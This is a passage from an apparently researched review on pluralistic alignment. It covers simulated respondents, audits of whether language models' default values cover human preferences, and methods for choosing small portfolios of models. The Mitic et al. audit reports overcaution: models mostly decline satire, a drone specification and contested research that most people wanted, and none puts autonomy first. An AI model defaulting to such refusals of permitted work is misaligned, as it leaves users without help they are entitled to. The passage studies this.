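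One experiment suggests that a developer can make simulated respondents more faithful to individuals and more realistic as a population at the same time. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a South Korean survey on COVID-19 misinformation after fine-tuning a small Qwen model on just 74 respondents. With a classifier added to choose among the answer options, the model had the best correlation with individuals' answers (0.37), the closest match to the population's distribution, and the most realistic relationships between people's characteristics and their beliefs. Its average error on individuals was slightly higher than the best method's (0.61 against 0.58). The same fine-tuning without the classifier did poorly on nearly every measure, so the way a model produces its answers can matter as much as the data. The experiment covered only one survey and one small model,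 and the model's accuracy varied between demographic groups.

### Do richer descriptions help?

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that describing each persona in more detail can worsen collapse. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. At each stage they measured the average distance between the personas in the model's internal activations. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed, a drop of 59%. In the base version of the model it fell by about 35%, so instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse without being its only cause.

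Distance between activations is an indirect measure, since two personas can have similar activations and still give different answers. But simple personas also did better at a practical task, predicting whether people would engage with companies' social media posts and emails. Predictions from personas with only an age and a gender were correct 61.8% of the time, compared with 50.7% to 52.7% for detailed customer profiles.

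The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount. Those customer profiles were invented, whereas Peng and colleagues used each person's real answers. This raised the correlation with individuals to 0.20, from 0.15 with demographics alone. Wang and colleagues found that a fifth of the attributes in their surveys carried about half of the information useful for predicting answers. A model may also leave much of the detail it receives unused. In the self-introductions that Xiao and colleagues collected, the models mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%.

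Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either. Turning reasoning off left Qwen3-32B's Coverage unchanged at 0.64. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning narrowed the range of survey answers, apparently by committing the model to one justification.

### Starting from the distribution

If separate imitations don't add up to a realistic population, a researcher can model the population first and fill in the individuals afterwards. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared the two approaches using profiles of 2,414 real Turkish survey respondents. In the individual approach, the model played 40 of these people separately and chose one of several options in a scenario as each person. The distribution-first approach used verbalized sampling, in which the model stated what share of the population would choose each option.

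On average, the individual approach assigned 69% of people to the most popular option, while the stated distribution assigned 36%. The concentration was greatest in scenarios with one obviously sensible answer. The comparison can't show which approach is right, because Özkan had no data on what real people chose in these scenarios.

For survey questions, Özkan had real human answers to compare against. Asking for the distribution of answers brought three model families 7 to 10 percentage points closer to the real shares, measured by total variation. But the spread overshot, rising from between 0.40 and 0.56 of the human level to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that level. Narrowing the distribution while preserving its average brought one model's ratio down to 1.11 and improved the match a little further.

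To produce individual answers, the method assigns each person one that fits both their profile and the stated distribution. In the car-free streets example, it would fix the city's split at 50%, 30% and 20%, then give "keep current access" to the 20% of residents whose profiles suited it best. This needs only one call to the model per question, however many people are simulated. It keeps the totals realistic but does not guarantee that the right people get each answer, and Özkan does not claim to predict individuals.

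A test on a past Turkish election shows the weaknesses of both approaches. The stated distribution was only 0.051 from the official result, but the model had probably memorized that result, so this is weak evidence of how the method would do on a new question. When the model predicted each person's vote from their values, it gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, compared with a true share of 42.6%. Supporters of different parties often had similar values, and the survey didn't record the loyalties that separated them, so the model kept choosing the most likely party.

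These mistakes would mislead a developer who used simulated people to decide which answers to offer. An answer that suited only the largest party's supporters would seem to serve 88% of voters but would actually serve 43%.

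## Do the models on offer, taken together, cover what people want?

Simulated people can be a poor guide to what a population wants, so some researchers have asked real people and compared their choices with what existing models provide. The comparison tests whether it would be enough to let every provider build the model it likes and send each user to the one that fits best. Matching can only choose among existing models, so if a hundred models all argue for expanding car-free streets, even perfect matching won't help the 20% of the city who want to keep current access.

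### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to their mother, and picked one of four short answers. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced.

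Most prompts used one of two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced answer 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression answer 1. A person's position was the average of their scores. 21 models also answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned.

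People in every country spread widely around the middle. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of two scales. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models.

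The gap is probably real but smaller than 59% suggests, and the figure doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what models say. The analysis left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random picking. It did so because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so counting it would have given that side two of the four options. But leaving it out discards people's most direct endorsement of an existing model. It also leaves the average American with only five or six scored choices across both scales, so chance alone would spread people's scores considerably, while each model's score averages over all the prompts. With the default answers included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though many still leaned towards survival values and the traditional scale stayed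 balanced.

### Why similar answers hide preferences

When the available answers are too similar, the next model also learns less about what users want. In the factorized reward model, a user's choice between two answers depends only on the components where the answers differ. If two answers to a grieving user are equally secular, no number of such comparisons would show whether the user wanted religious consolation. The learner therefore needs varied answers as well as varied users, which Kang's analysis showed are beneficial.

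Preference datasets usually contain answers sampled independently from one or more models. If a model offers religious consolation 4% of the time, four independent samples include it only 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that, on their own prompts, an average of 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these rates.

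They propose **negatively correlated sampling**, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The simplest version is to prompt one model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values. This raised the two rates to 60% and 53%, even though the prompt didn't mention any of the values being measured.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers built three versions of the PRISM dataset with the same prompts but different candidate answers. GPT-4o then acted as an annotator who always preferred one end of a scale. After training on these choices, they measured how often the new model's answers expressed the target value more strongly than the original model's, so 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama after supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

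| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Answers from one model asked to vary them beat answers from 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons, across four training methods and two model sizes. Different models give similar answers, as the Artificial Hivemind study also found, so sampling from more models is a weak substitute for asking for variety.

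The same judge labelled the data and scored the results in all three versions, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference. But the judge had one fixed taste, and real people's preferences are weaker and more mixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the benefit on only two value scales. If a model's four "diverse" answers never differ on something a user cares about, they can't reveal that preference.

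They used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to see how people disagree about the same prompt. The annotators are still not representative of their countries, partly because all of them needed some English.

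### Which value comes first?

Llama could write traditional answers when asked for variety, so the gap lies in what models do by default. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the defaults of 23 models with the preferences of 1,649 people in the United States, using ten scenarios, one for each pair of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one scenario, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter. The model can talk the user through the decision first, which counts as helpfulness, or just write the letter, which counts as autonomy.

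Everyone saw each scenario twice with the options in reverse order, and only consistent choices counted. Models answered 21 wordings of each scenario. In these five scenarios, the figures give the share of consistent choices that went to the option most people preferred:

| Scenario | Option most people preferred | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation letter | Discuss the decision first (helpfulness) | 64% | 98% |
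| Replacing chemotherapy with an alternative treatment | State the survival odds first (honesty) | 62% | 99% |
| Satire using male stereotypes | Write it as asked (autonomy) | 74% | 30% |
| Long-range drone for disaster relief | Help with the full specification (autonomy) | 55% | 14% |
| Student paper on racial achievement gaps | Include the contested research (honesty) | 57% | 15% |

The first two rows show the pattern we would expect if training amplifies majorities. Most people and nearly all the models agree about the resignation letter, but the 36% who would just write it have almost no model that does so by default. In the last three rows, the models usually go against the majority.

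Mitic and colleagues then calculated, for each person and each model, the share of consistent choices that each value won. Safety came first for 32.6% of people, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. Among the models, safety came first for nine, honesty for seven and equity for seven. Autonomy or helpfulness came first for 37% of people but for none of the models.

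### A limit that matching cannot remove

Suppose a user gives value $k$ a weight $w_k$, a model gives it $\alpha_k$, and the user's benefit is $\sum_k w_k\alpha_k$. The best conceivable model for this user puts all its weight on their top value $r$, for a benefit of $w_r$. Let $s$ be the user's second-largest weight, $m = w_r - s$ the margin between the two, and $c_r$ the largest weight that any available model gives to $r$. Then for every available model,

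$$\sum_k w_k\alpha_k \;\le\; \alpha_r w_r + (1-\alpha_r)\,s \;=\; s+\alpha_r m \;\le\; s + c_r m.$$

The ideal benefit is $s+m$, so the user's regret is at least $(1-c_r)\,m$, even if a matching system always matches them with the best model. For people who put autonomy first, the average margin is 0.154 and the highest weight any model gives autonomy is 0.161, so their average regret is at least 0.129. Their actual average regret, with each person matched to the best of the 23 models, is 0.201, the highest of any group.

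### Fit, equality and a small portfolio

The "trilemma" of the paper's title is that a provider may be unable to give each user a good fit, keep regret about equal across groups and offer only a few models, all at once. Let $\zeta$ be the smallest gap in average regret between the worst-served and best-served groups that any portfolio the provider can afford achieves when each user gets the best model for them in it. If users instead get models within $\varepsilon$ of their best, no group's average regret rises by more than $\varepsilon$, so the gap is still at least $\zeta-\varepsilon$. If $\zeta > \delta+\varepsilon$, the provider therefore can't keep the gap to $\delta$ or less.

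The theorem nearly restates its own premise, and what matters is how large the gap is in practice. To find out, Mitic and colleagues considered hypothetical models that each put all their weight on a single value. The portfolio of three such models with the lowest mean regret consists of a safety model, an honesty model and an autonomy model:

| Users' top value | Share of users | Regret with the 23 real models | Regret with the three hypothetical models |
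|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 0.106 | 0 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 0.137 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0.201 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 0.175 | 0.215 |
| All users | 100% | 0.140 | 0.032 |

Mean regret falls by more than three-quarters, yet the people who put equity first end up worse off than before. They are the smallest group, so a provider that minimizes mean regret has little reason to give them one of its three models. Replacing the safety model with an equity model raises mean regret to 0.045 but lowers the worst-off group's regret to 0.093. With four models, the same set minimizes both figures.

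The 0.093 may not be the lowest possible figure for three models, because the search covered only single-value models, which have been proven sufficient only for the mean, not for the worst-served group. Equal regret is also an odd goal on its own, since a provider can narrow the gap by serving the better-off groups worse.

### How much of the gap is real?

The regret figures compare real models with an ideal that the test can hardly register. Each value appears in only four of the ten scenarios, so someone who answers all ten consistently can't give any value a weight above 0.4. GPT-5's weight of 0.394 on safety is almost as high as the test allows, but the hypothetical models have weights of 1. Suppose a user ranks the five values and always follows the ranking, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A model that makes the same choice in every scenario has the same weights, and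 the user's benefit from it is

$$0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2 = 0.30.$$

The ideal benefit is 0.40, so even a model that agrees with this user about everything leaves a regret of 0.10. The real models' average regret of 0.140 looks less bad by comparison.

This happens because benefit is linear in the weights, so an extreme model is ideal even for someone with balanced values. Mitic and colleagues defend linearity as the assumption most favorable to existing models, but they also report an alternative in which a user's ideal is their own profile and regret is the distance to the nearest model. By this measure, a pair of single-value models for honesty and autonomy does 3.6 times worse than the 23 real models, though it had 47% less regret than them by the linear measure. Three moderate models, placed to suit the participants, beat the real ones only slightly (regret of 0.217 against 0.226).

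Both measures point to the same missing option, a model that gives autonomy more weight. A search for the best two moderate models produced one that gave autonomy a weight of 0.31, about twice that of any real model. The 23 real models together came only 17.5% closer to people's profiles than a single average model would.

Measurement noise also makes the models look less varied, relative to people, than they are. Each person's profile comes from one pass through ten scenarios, while each model's is an average over 420 trials, so people look more scattered than they are. The models' profiles span a region 0.1% as large as the region people's profiles span. This rose to 2.2% when the researchers measured each model as briefly as a person, and to 23% when they also compared the 23 models with random groups of 23 people.

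Only part of the 37% figure is well supported, for the same reason. When the models were measured as briefly as people, 97% of simulated repetitions still had no autonomy-first model, but only 17% had no helpfulness-first model. The label "helpfulness" is also debatable, since many people would say that the helpful response to a request for a resignation letter is to write one.

The audit covers only default behaviour, which users or developers can often change with an instruction. In the value-conflict experiments described earlier, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max put any of ten values first when told to. Mitic and colleagues reply that most people get the default, and that steering requires knowing what to ask for. An autonomy-first preset might therefore close much of the gap without retraining, if providers offered one.

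Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Autonomy's weight fell between the oldest and newest versions in five of the six model families tested, mainly in the low-stakes scenarios about satire and resignation, but we don't know whether the trend has continued in current models. All the researchers work at a company, Kera Health Platforms, and chose the scenarios and their labels themselves, so a replication with other scenarios would be valuable.

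Models are narrower in some fields than in others. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred values from clinical decisions and found no evidence that leading models were less diverse than a panel of physicians. But a patient usually deals with whichever model the clinic provides, so variety across the market may not reach them.

### Can competition align providers with users?

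An audit treats the models on offer as fixed, but providers can change them to attract users. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition could serve everyone well even if no provider shares its users' goals. A drug company's medical assistant, for example, might favour the company's own products.

In this model, each provider first commits to how its system will converse. Each user then picks the system that serves them best and decides what to do. A provider can treat every user differently if personalization is allowed, but must otherwise use the same policy for everyone.

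The main theorem needs two assumptions. First, a provider's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. Second, each user's benefit is a weighted combination, with no negative weights, of the parts that different providers attach to that user, so no single provider has to want what the user wants.

Under these assumptions, personalization guarantees that in every equilibrium, each user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information the providers share. An equilibrium is a situation in which no provider can gain by changing its own policy. Suppose a user's benefit is half of provider 1's part plus half of provider 2's, and a better policy would raise it by 0.2. The two parts must then rise by 0.4 in total, so at least one provider gains from offering that policy. That provider can offer the policy to this user alone, without affecting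 anyone else, and the user will switch. A situation in which the user is badly served therefore can't be an equilibrium.

The argument fails without personalization. Suppose Mia and Leo need the same information. Provider 1 gains 1 if Mia gets it but loses 2 if Leo does, while provider 2 gains 1 if Leo gets it but loses 2 if Mia does. Without personalization, each provider must inform both users or neither. Sharing the information would leave either provider with a net loss of 1, so both withhold it. With personalization, provider 1 would tell Mia and provider 2 would tell Leo. Collina and colleagues prove that outcomes without personalization can be almost worthless to every user, even when both assumptions hold exactly.

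This argument does support per-user optimization, but it assumes away most of what makes coverage hard: providers are assumed to know who each user is, an extra policy to cost nothing, and users to know which system serves them best. A user who mistakes flattery for good advice would reward the wrong provider. The theorem also guarantees nothing to someone whose benefit isn't a combination of what providers want. That person still faces a supply problem, though the shortage is of suitable incentives rather than suitable models.

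### Do more providers help?

Collina and colleagues checked how well such assumptions fit data from OpinionQA, a 2023 collection of survey answers by people and language models. They treated demographic groups as users and models as providers. Weighted combinations of several models matched a group's answers better than the best single model, and the match improved as they added models, though by less each time. Among political groups, very conservative people were consistently the hardest to match.

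They also tested a stricter assumption under which users are protected even without personalization. Here each provider's payoff must be approximately a weighted sum of the users' own benefits. If providers can reveal everything they know, user $i$ is guaranteed the same benchmark as before, minus

$$2\varepsilon\,t_i,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the approximation and $t_i$, the "transfer factor", is one divided by the largest weight that any provider gives that user. A user whom every provider nearly ignores has a huge transfer factor and so almost no guarantee.

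With one provider, the worst-served political group's factor ranged from about 7 for the best model to over 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two more providers cut the factor by orders of magnitude, because different models gave weight to different groups. Even a factor of 7 is not very reassuring, because an error of 0.05 would then lower the guarantee by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Dividing the population into more groups did not improve the guarantee. As the number of groups rose from two to five, the worst group's transfer factor grew faster than the approximation error fell. Each added group needs a provider that gives it real weight, and splitting users more finely doesn't create one. Part of the transfer factor's growth arises because the experiment defined a provider's payoff as an average over groups, so each group's share shrinks as groups are added. The result concerns the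 guarantee without personalization, so it is not evidence against tailoring models to individuals.

The models in this experiment were not competing for users, and a model's survey answers may have little to do with its owner's commercial interests. The theorem also leaves out some of a provider's costs. Mitic and colleagues point out that each distinct model a provider offers adds to the cost of safety testing, documentation and monitoring, however few people use it. A provider facing those costs will offer only a few models, even if its users would be better off with many.

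## How can a small set of models or answers be chosen to cover many preferences?

A provider that can offer only a few models or answers has to choose which ones. With 500 candidates, there are more than 250 billion possible sets of five, too many to check. Most methods build the set one member at a time, each time adding the candidate that most helps the people the set doesn't yet serve well.

### How good is one-at-a-time selection?

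This method is greedy: it takes the best next step without looking further ahead. In the earlier three-profile example, it would pick $x_1$ and then $x_3$, which is the best pair. In other cases it can miss the best pair. Suppose model L suits 36% of users, model R suits a different 36%, and model M suits 40%, with 20% from L's users and 20% from R's. The greedy method picks M first. Adding L or R then raises the total by 16% to 56%, but L and R together would have suited 72%.

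The loss is limited if the score is **monotone** and submodular. Monotone means that adding a member never lowers the score. Submodular means that adding a member to a large set raises the score by no more than adding it to a smaller set within that one. The average benefit users get from the best member of the set for them has both properties.

Let $f$ be such a score, with $f = 0$ for the empty set, and let $S^*$ be the best possible set of $k$ members. Suppose the greedy method has built the set $S_i$ after $i$ steps. Adding all of $S^*$ to it would raise the score to at least $f(S^*)$. By submodularity, the separate gains from adding each member of $S^*$ must sum to at least the remaining gap, $f(S^*) - f(S_i)$, so at least one of those $k$ members would close $1/k$ of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1-1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$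 steps

$$f(S_k) \;\ge\; \Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1k\big)^k\Big) f(S^*) \;\ge\; \Big(1-\tfrac1e\Big) f(S^*) \approx 0.63\, f(S^*).$$

With two members, the greedy method is guaranteed at least 75% of the best score, and its choice of M and L achieves 78%. The guarantee dates from 1978, and researchers still use it. For example, *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses it to speed up an exact search for personas that cover a large pool.

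A provider can also fix the share of users it wants to serve and look for the smallest set of models that reaches it, which is the set cover problem. If $k^*$ models are enough to serve all $n$ users, some model always serves at least $1/k^*$ of those still unserved, so the greedy method needs at most about $k^*\ln n$ models. For 89,000 users that could be 11 times the minimum, but the gap is often much smaller. In one test by Moondra and colleagues on Arena votes, the greedy method needed five rankings and a slower method based on integer programming needed four.

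### Scores that lose the guarantee

Multiplying coverage by average quality breaks the guarantee. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney et al., 2025) uses a similar score, the average reward of a set multiplied by its diversity. Suppose two answers each earn a reward of 0.9 and together have a diversity of 0.5, so the set scores 0.45. Adding a third answer with a reward of 0.3 raises the diversity to 0.6 but lowers the average reward to 0.7, so the score falls to 0.42. Users can ignore the third answer, so adding it leaves nobody worse off, but a provider using this score would reject it even if a minority wanted it. The paper avoids this problem because it compares only sets of the same size, and it uses the score to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning, not to choose a portfolio.

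The benefit of the worst-off group is monotone but not submodular. Suppose two groups each want a different answer and a third answer pleases nobody. Any one of the three alone leaves at least one group with nothing, so the greedy method scores all three equally and may not pick the useful ones. Maximizing the average avoids this problem but can leave out a small group, as happened to people who put equity first in the coverage trilemma.

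Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Few for Many*, deal with the worst-off case by adjusting all members of the set together. In terms of regret, they look for

$$\min_{|P|=K}\;\max_u\;\mathrm{regret}_u(P),$$

and replace the sharp maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that they can use gradient descent. Their aim is to cover more than 100 objectives with about five solutions. Each user's satisfaction could be one such objective.

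Choosing members that are as different as possible from one another is a poor way to cover a population. Moon and colleagues measured what share of a pool of personas had a selected persona nearby, using distances between the personas' descriptions. Random selection covered 59% of the pool and selection for coverage 90%, but the most spread-out set covered only 0.5% because its members were outliers with hardly any neighbours. Outliers may still help with brainstorming, which was the purpose of the study.

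Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Gap Detection*, also add answers one at a time, but without any data about users. They look for a new answer that maximizes its relevance to the question multiplied by its distance from the nearest existing answer. On 90 open-ended questions, this reduced the average similarity between answers from 0.78 to 0.69. But these figures measure similarity between texts, so the result doesn't show that anybody wanted the new answers.

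### PALM: from infinitely many profiles to a few models

Kim and colleagues start from preference profiles instead of texts. Each profile is a way of weighting the rewards. Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), builds a portfolio with a nearly optimal model for every profile. There are infinitely many weightings, but a model trained for one is usually nearly as good for similar ones, so the portfolio doesn't need a separate model for each.

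PALM first builds a grid of reward weightings. It sets the largest weight to 1, chooses each of the others from 0, $\alpha$, $\alpha(1+\mu)$, $\alpha(1+\mu)^2$ and so on up to 1, then rescales them all to sum to one. With two rewards, $\alpha = 1/8$ and $\mu = 1$, this gives nine weightings: (1, 0), (0.89, 0.11), (0.8, 0.2), (0.67, 0.33), (0.5, 0.5) and the mirror images of the first four. An evenly spaced grid can cause large relative errors in small weights. With steps of 0.1, a user with weights of (0.95, 0.05) might be matched to (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight.

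Training a model for every point on the grid would cost too much, so PALM next runs what Kim and colleagues call a lazy search. It trains a new model only where it can't show that an existing one is good enough. Here is an invented example with two rewards, no KL penalty and a tolerance of 10%:

| Model | Weights it was trained for | Helpfulness reward | Brevity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
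| B | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Suppose PALM has trained models A and B, which are worth 0.70 and 0.75 to a user with equal weights. The best possible value for this user is unknown, but PALM can calculate a ceiling. Any one model's value changes linearly with the weights. The best possible value at each point is the highest of these lines, so it is a convex function and can't rise above a straight line between two known optima. Both known optima are 1, so the ceiling at equal weights is also 1. Since 0.75 is more than 10% below that, PALM trains model C, which is worth 0.85 to this user.

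For a user with weights of (0.75, 0.25), models A and C are both worth 0.85, and the ceiling is 0.925, halfway between 1 and 0.85. The existing models reach 92% of the ceiling, so PALM doesn't need to train another. The same check succeeds for every other weighting. PALM has two other ceilings, based on how similar the weightings are, and uses whichever is lowest. When several weightings remain uncovered, it trains a model for the one with the largest possible shortfall.

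The last step removes redundant models from the portfolio. PALM lists the grid points that each trained model covers and applies the greedy method for set cover. If the tolerance in the example were 15%, C alone would cover everyone, so PALM would drop A and B.

### The guarantee and its price

If $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are the overall tolerances, Kim and colleagues prove that for every weighting $w$, the final portfolio $P$ satisfies

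$$\max_{\pi\in P} J_w(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-2\mu)\max_{\pi} J_w(\pi) \;-\; \big(3d\alpha R_{\max} + 2\mu f_{\max}\big),$$

$$|P| \;\le\; d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of rewards, $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward any model can get across all of them, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest KL penalty. The theorem assumes that training finds the best model for each weighting, and any shortfall in training adds to the error.

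The bound on size grows exponentially with the number of rewards, $d$. At $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is about 560 models for two rewards and 86 million for four. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in multi-objective optimization, where covering every trade-off can take exponentially many solutions. If each user cares about only a few of the rewards, PALM can build a separate grid for each of those combinations. For a fixed number of rewards per user, the bound then grows only polynomially with $d$.

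Actual portfolios can be far smaller than the bound. Kim and colleagues' largest experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompts from HelpSteer (a dataset of rated answers) and a reward model called ArmoRM, which gives 19 scores. They used four of those scores. Each weight could take 16 values before rescaling, and at least one weight had to equal 1, so the grid had $16^4 - 15^4 = 14{,}911$ weightings. The same grid for all 19 scores would have about $5\times10^{22}$. PALM trained only 11 or 12 models, depending on the run, and kept five.

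On 50 test weightings, the largest shortfall from a purpose-trained model averaged 6.8% with PALM's five models, 14.6% with five evenly spaced weightings, and 41% with five random ones. PALM had an advantage because it picked its five from about twice as many trained models. But when Kim and colleagues ran the same search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, with a similar number of training runs, the results were still generally worse than PALM's. The theorem doesn't guarantee the measured 6.8%, because the researchers tuned the tolerances without enforcing all its conditions.

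Spacing weights evenly can waste places in a portfolio, because a provider can't tell from the distance between two models' weights how differently they will behave. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The models with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) gave almost the same answer, that it isn't wrong but one should consider the ethics. PALM chose (0.70, 0.30) instead of the even split, and that model answered that people generally consider it wrong.

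### One ranking or several?

Public leaderboards raise a similar problem because they summarize many people's preferences in one ranking. Suppose half of voters choose model A over model B nine times out of ten and the other half do the reverse. The pooled votes are tied, so a single Bradley–Terry ranking gives the models equal scores and predicts that every voter is equally likely to choose either one. Moondra and colleagues call this hedging. A separate ranking for each half would predict nine votes in ten correctly.

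A reported 72% of decisive votes on Arena cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. The overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten. Neither figure proves that voters fall into groups with different tastes. If everyone chose the better model 64% of the time and made a random mistake otherwise, 72% of votes would also cancel out. Better evidence for such groups is that rankings fitted only to votes in one language match those votes much more closely than the overall ranking does.

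Moondra and colleagues then fitted 389 rankings, one to all the votes and the rest to groups defined by language, task or both. They counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking in a portfolio gave the actual winner a chance of winning that met a set threshold. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the ranking fitted to all the votes covered 21% at the same threshold. With a threshold of 65%, the greedy method chose the rankings fitted to Thai votes, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on mathematics, Arabic votes on code and Romanian votes on specialist knowledge.

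The study concludes that nearly all users belong to one of five "preference clusters", but the 96% coverage is weak evidence for this. Two opposite rankings would cover every vote if they made a confident prediction for every pair, since one of them must be right. Five random rankings that did the same would cover about 97%, because the chance that all five are wrong about a vote is 1 in 32. The study also scored the rankings on the same votes it had used to fit them. A fairer test would assign each voter to a ranking in advance, perhaps by language, and then predict new votes.

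A portfolio of models is closer to what a provider needs than a ranking is. A vote compares only two models, so Moondra and colleagues estimated how each voter would feel about the others from the rankings that best predicted that vote. Using these estimates, they found that six well-chosen models cover twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. The factor of two is doubtful because the results for the two groups don't seem to use the same measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own covers 10.6% of votes in the results for the overall ranking but 16.2% in the results for the chosen portfolio.

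The top models in the overall ranking overlap in the votes they cover. The first model covers 10.6% of votes, and adding the second and third raises this only to 12.1%. The second is an earlier version of the first, so people who dislike one will probably dislike the other.

### Training a model to write a varied set

A provider can also apply the idea to a single model that writes several answers at once. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train a model to write three answers one after another, so that each can differ from those before it. Every answer $y$ gets a list of rewards $r(x,y)$ instead of a single number. The score for the set $S$ is

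$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\; w\cdot r(x,y)\Big],$$

where the weights $w$ are drawn at random. This has the same form as the average best-available benefit, with random weightings in place of users. It is therefore monotone, and submodular too.

Suppose there are two rewards and room for two answers. Two copies of a balanced answer with rewards (0.6, 0.6) score 0.6. Two specialized answers with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.75, because only the better one counts under each weighting. Ordinary training with equal weights would favour the balanced answer both times, since a specialized answer alone earns only 0.5.

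Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) is designed to improve search, not to serve users with different tastes. Many AI systems generate a batch of answers and keep the one that scores highest on a fixed test, and a varied batch is more likely to contain a good answer. On reading questions that require several steps, the best of 30 answers scored 0.832 after VPO and 0.728 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the model to write several answers but scoring them with fixed weights gave 0.633, so the gain didn't come just from writing several answers. On programming problems, VPO did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning when the model had only one attempt.

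VPO was least successful in the test closest to pluralism. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used five ArmoRM scores as the rewards on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot prompts. The scores rose and fell almost together, so there were few trade-offs to cover, and VPO's best answers were no better than those from ordinary methods. People may well disagree about such answers in ways that the five scores don't measure.

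### What these methods take for granted

A portfolio can cover only the differences that its inputs record. Kim and colleagues excluded verbosity and complexity from the candidate scores before choosing four for the HelpSteer experiment. Yet length was one of the most common reasons for disagreement in the preference data that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined. PALM's weights also can't be negative, so a weight on a verbosity score could represent a preference for longer answers but not for shorter ones.

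Kim and colleagues tested the finished portfolios on all 19 scores and found only a moderate loss. But half of the 100 test weightings used just the original four scores, and another 40 spread their weight widely, with the largest weight in each averaging about 0.19. Few weightings represented someone who cares mostly about one of the other 15 scores.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) selects a set of models or reward functions without needing a fixed list of rewards or labelled groups. It starts with many candidates and puts people's recorded preferences in a random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first preference, then narrows those down using the second, and so on. When two groups disagree, the result depends on whose preference comes first, so repeating the process with new orders can produce candidates for both. But a careless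 answer can also come first, and the method can't directly distinguish it from a minority view.

Weighted sums leave out some preferences even when the list of rewards is complete. Suppose one answer is a compromise, with rewards of (0.45, 0.45) for thoroughness and brevity, and two extreme answers have (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a user's weights sum to 1, the compromise always scores 0.45 and one of the extremes scores at least 0.5, so neither PALM nor VPO would ever need to include the compromise. A user who finds both extremes useless would prefer the compromise, but no set of weights can express that preference. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that weighted sums can't find every worthwhile trade-off.

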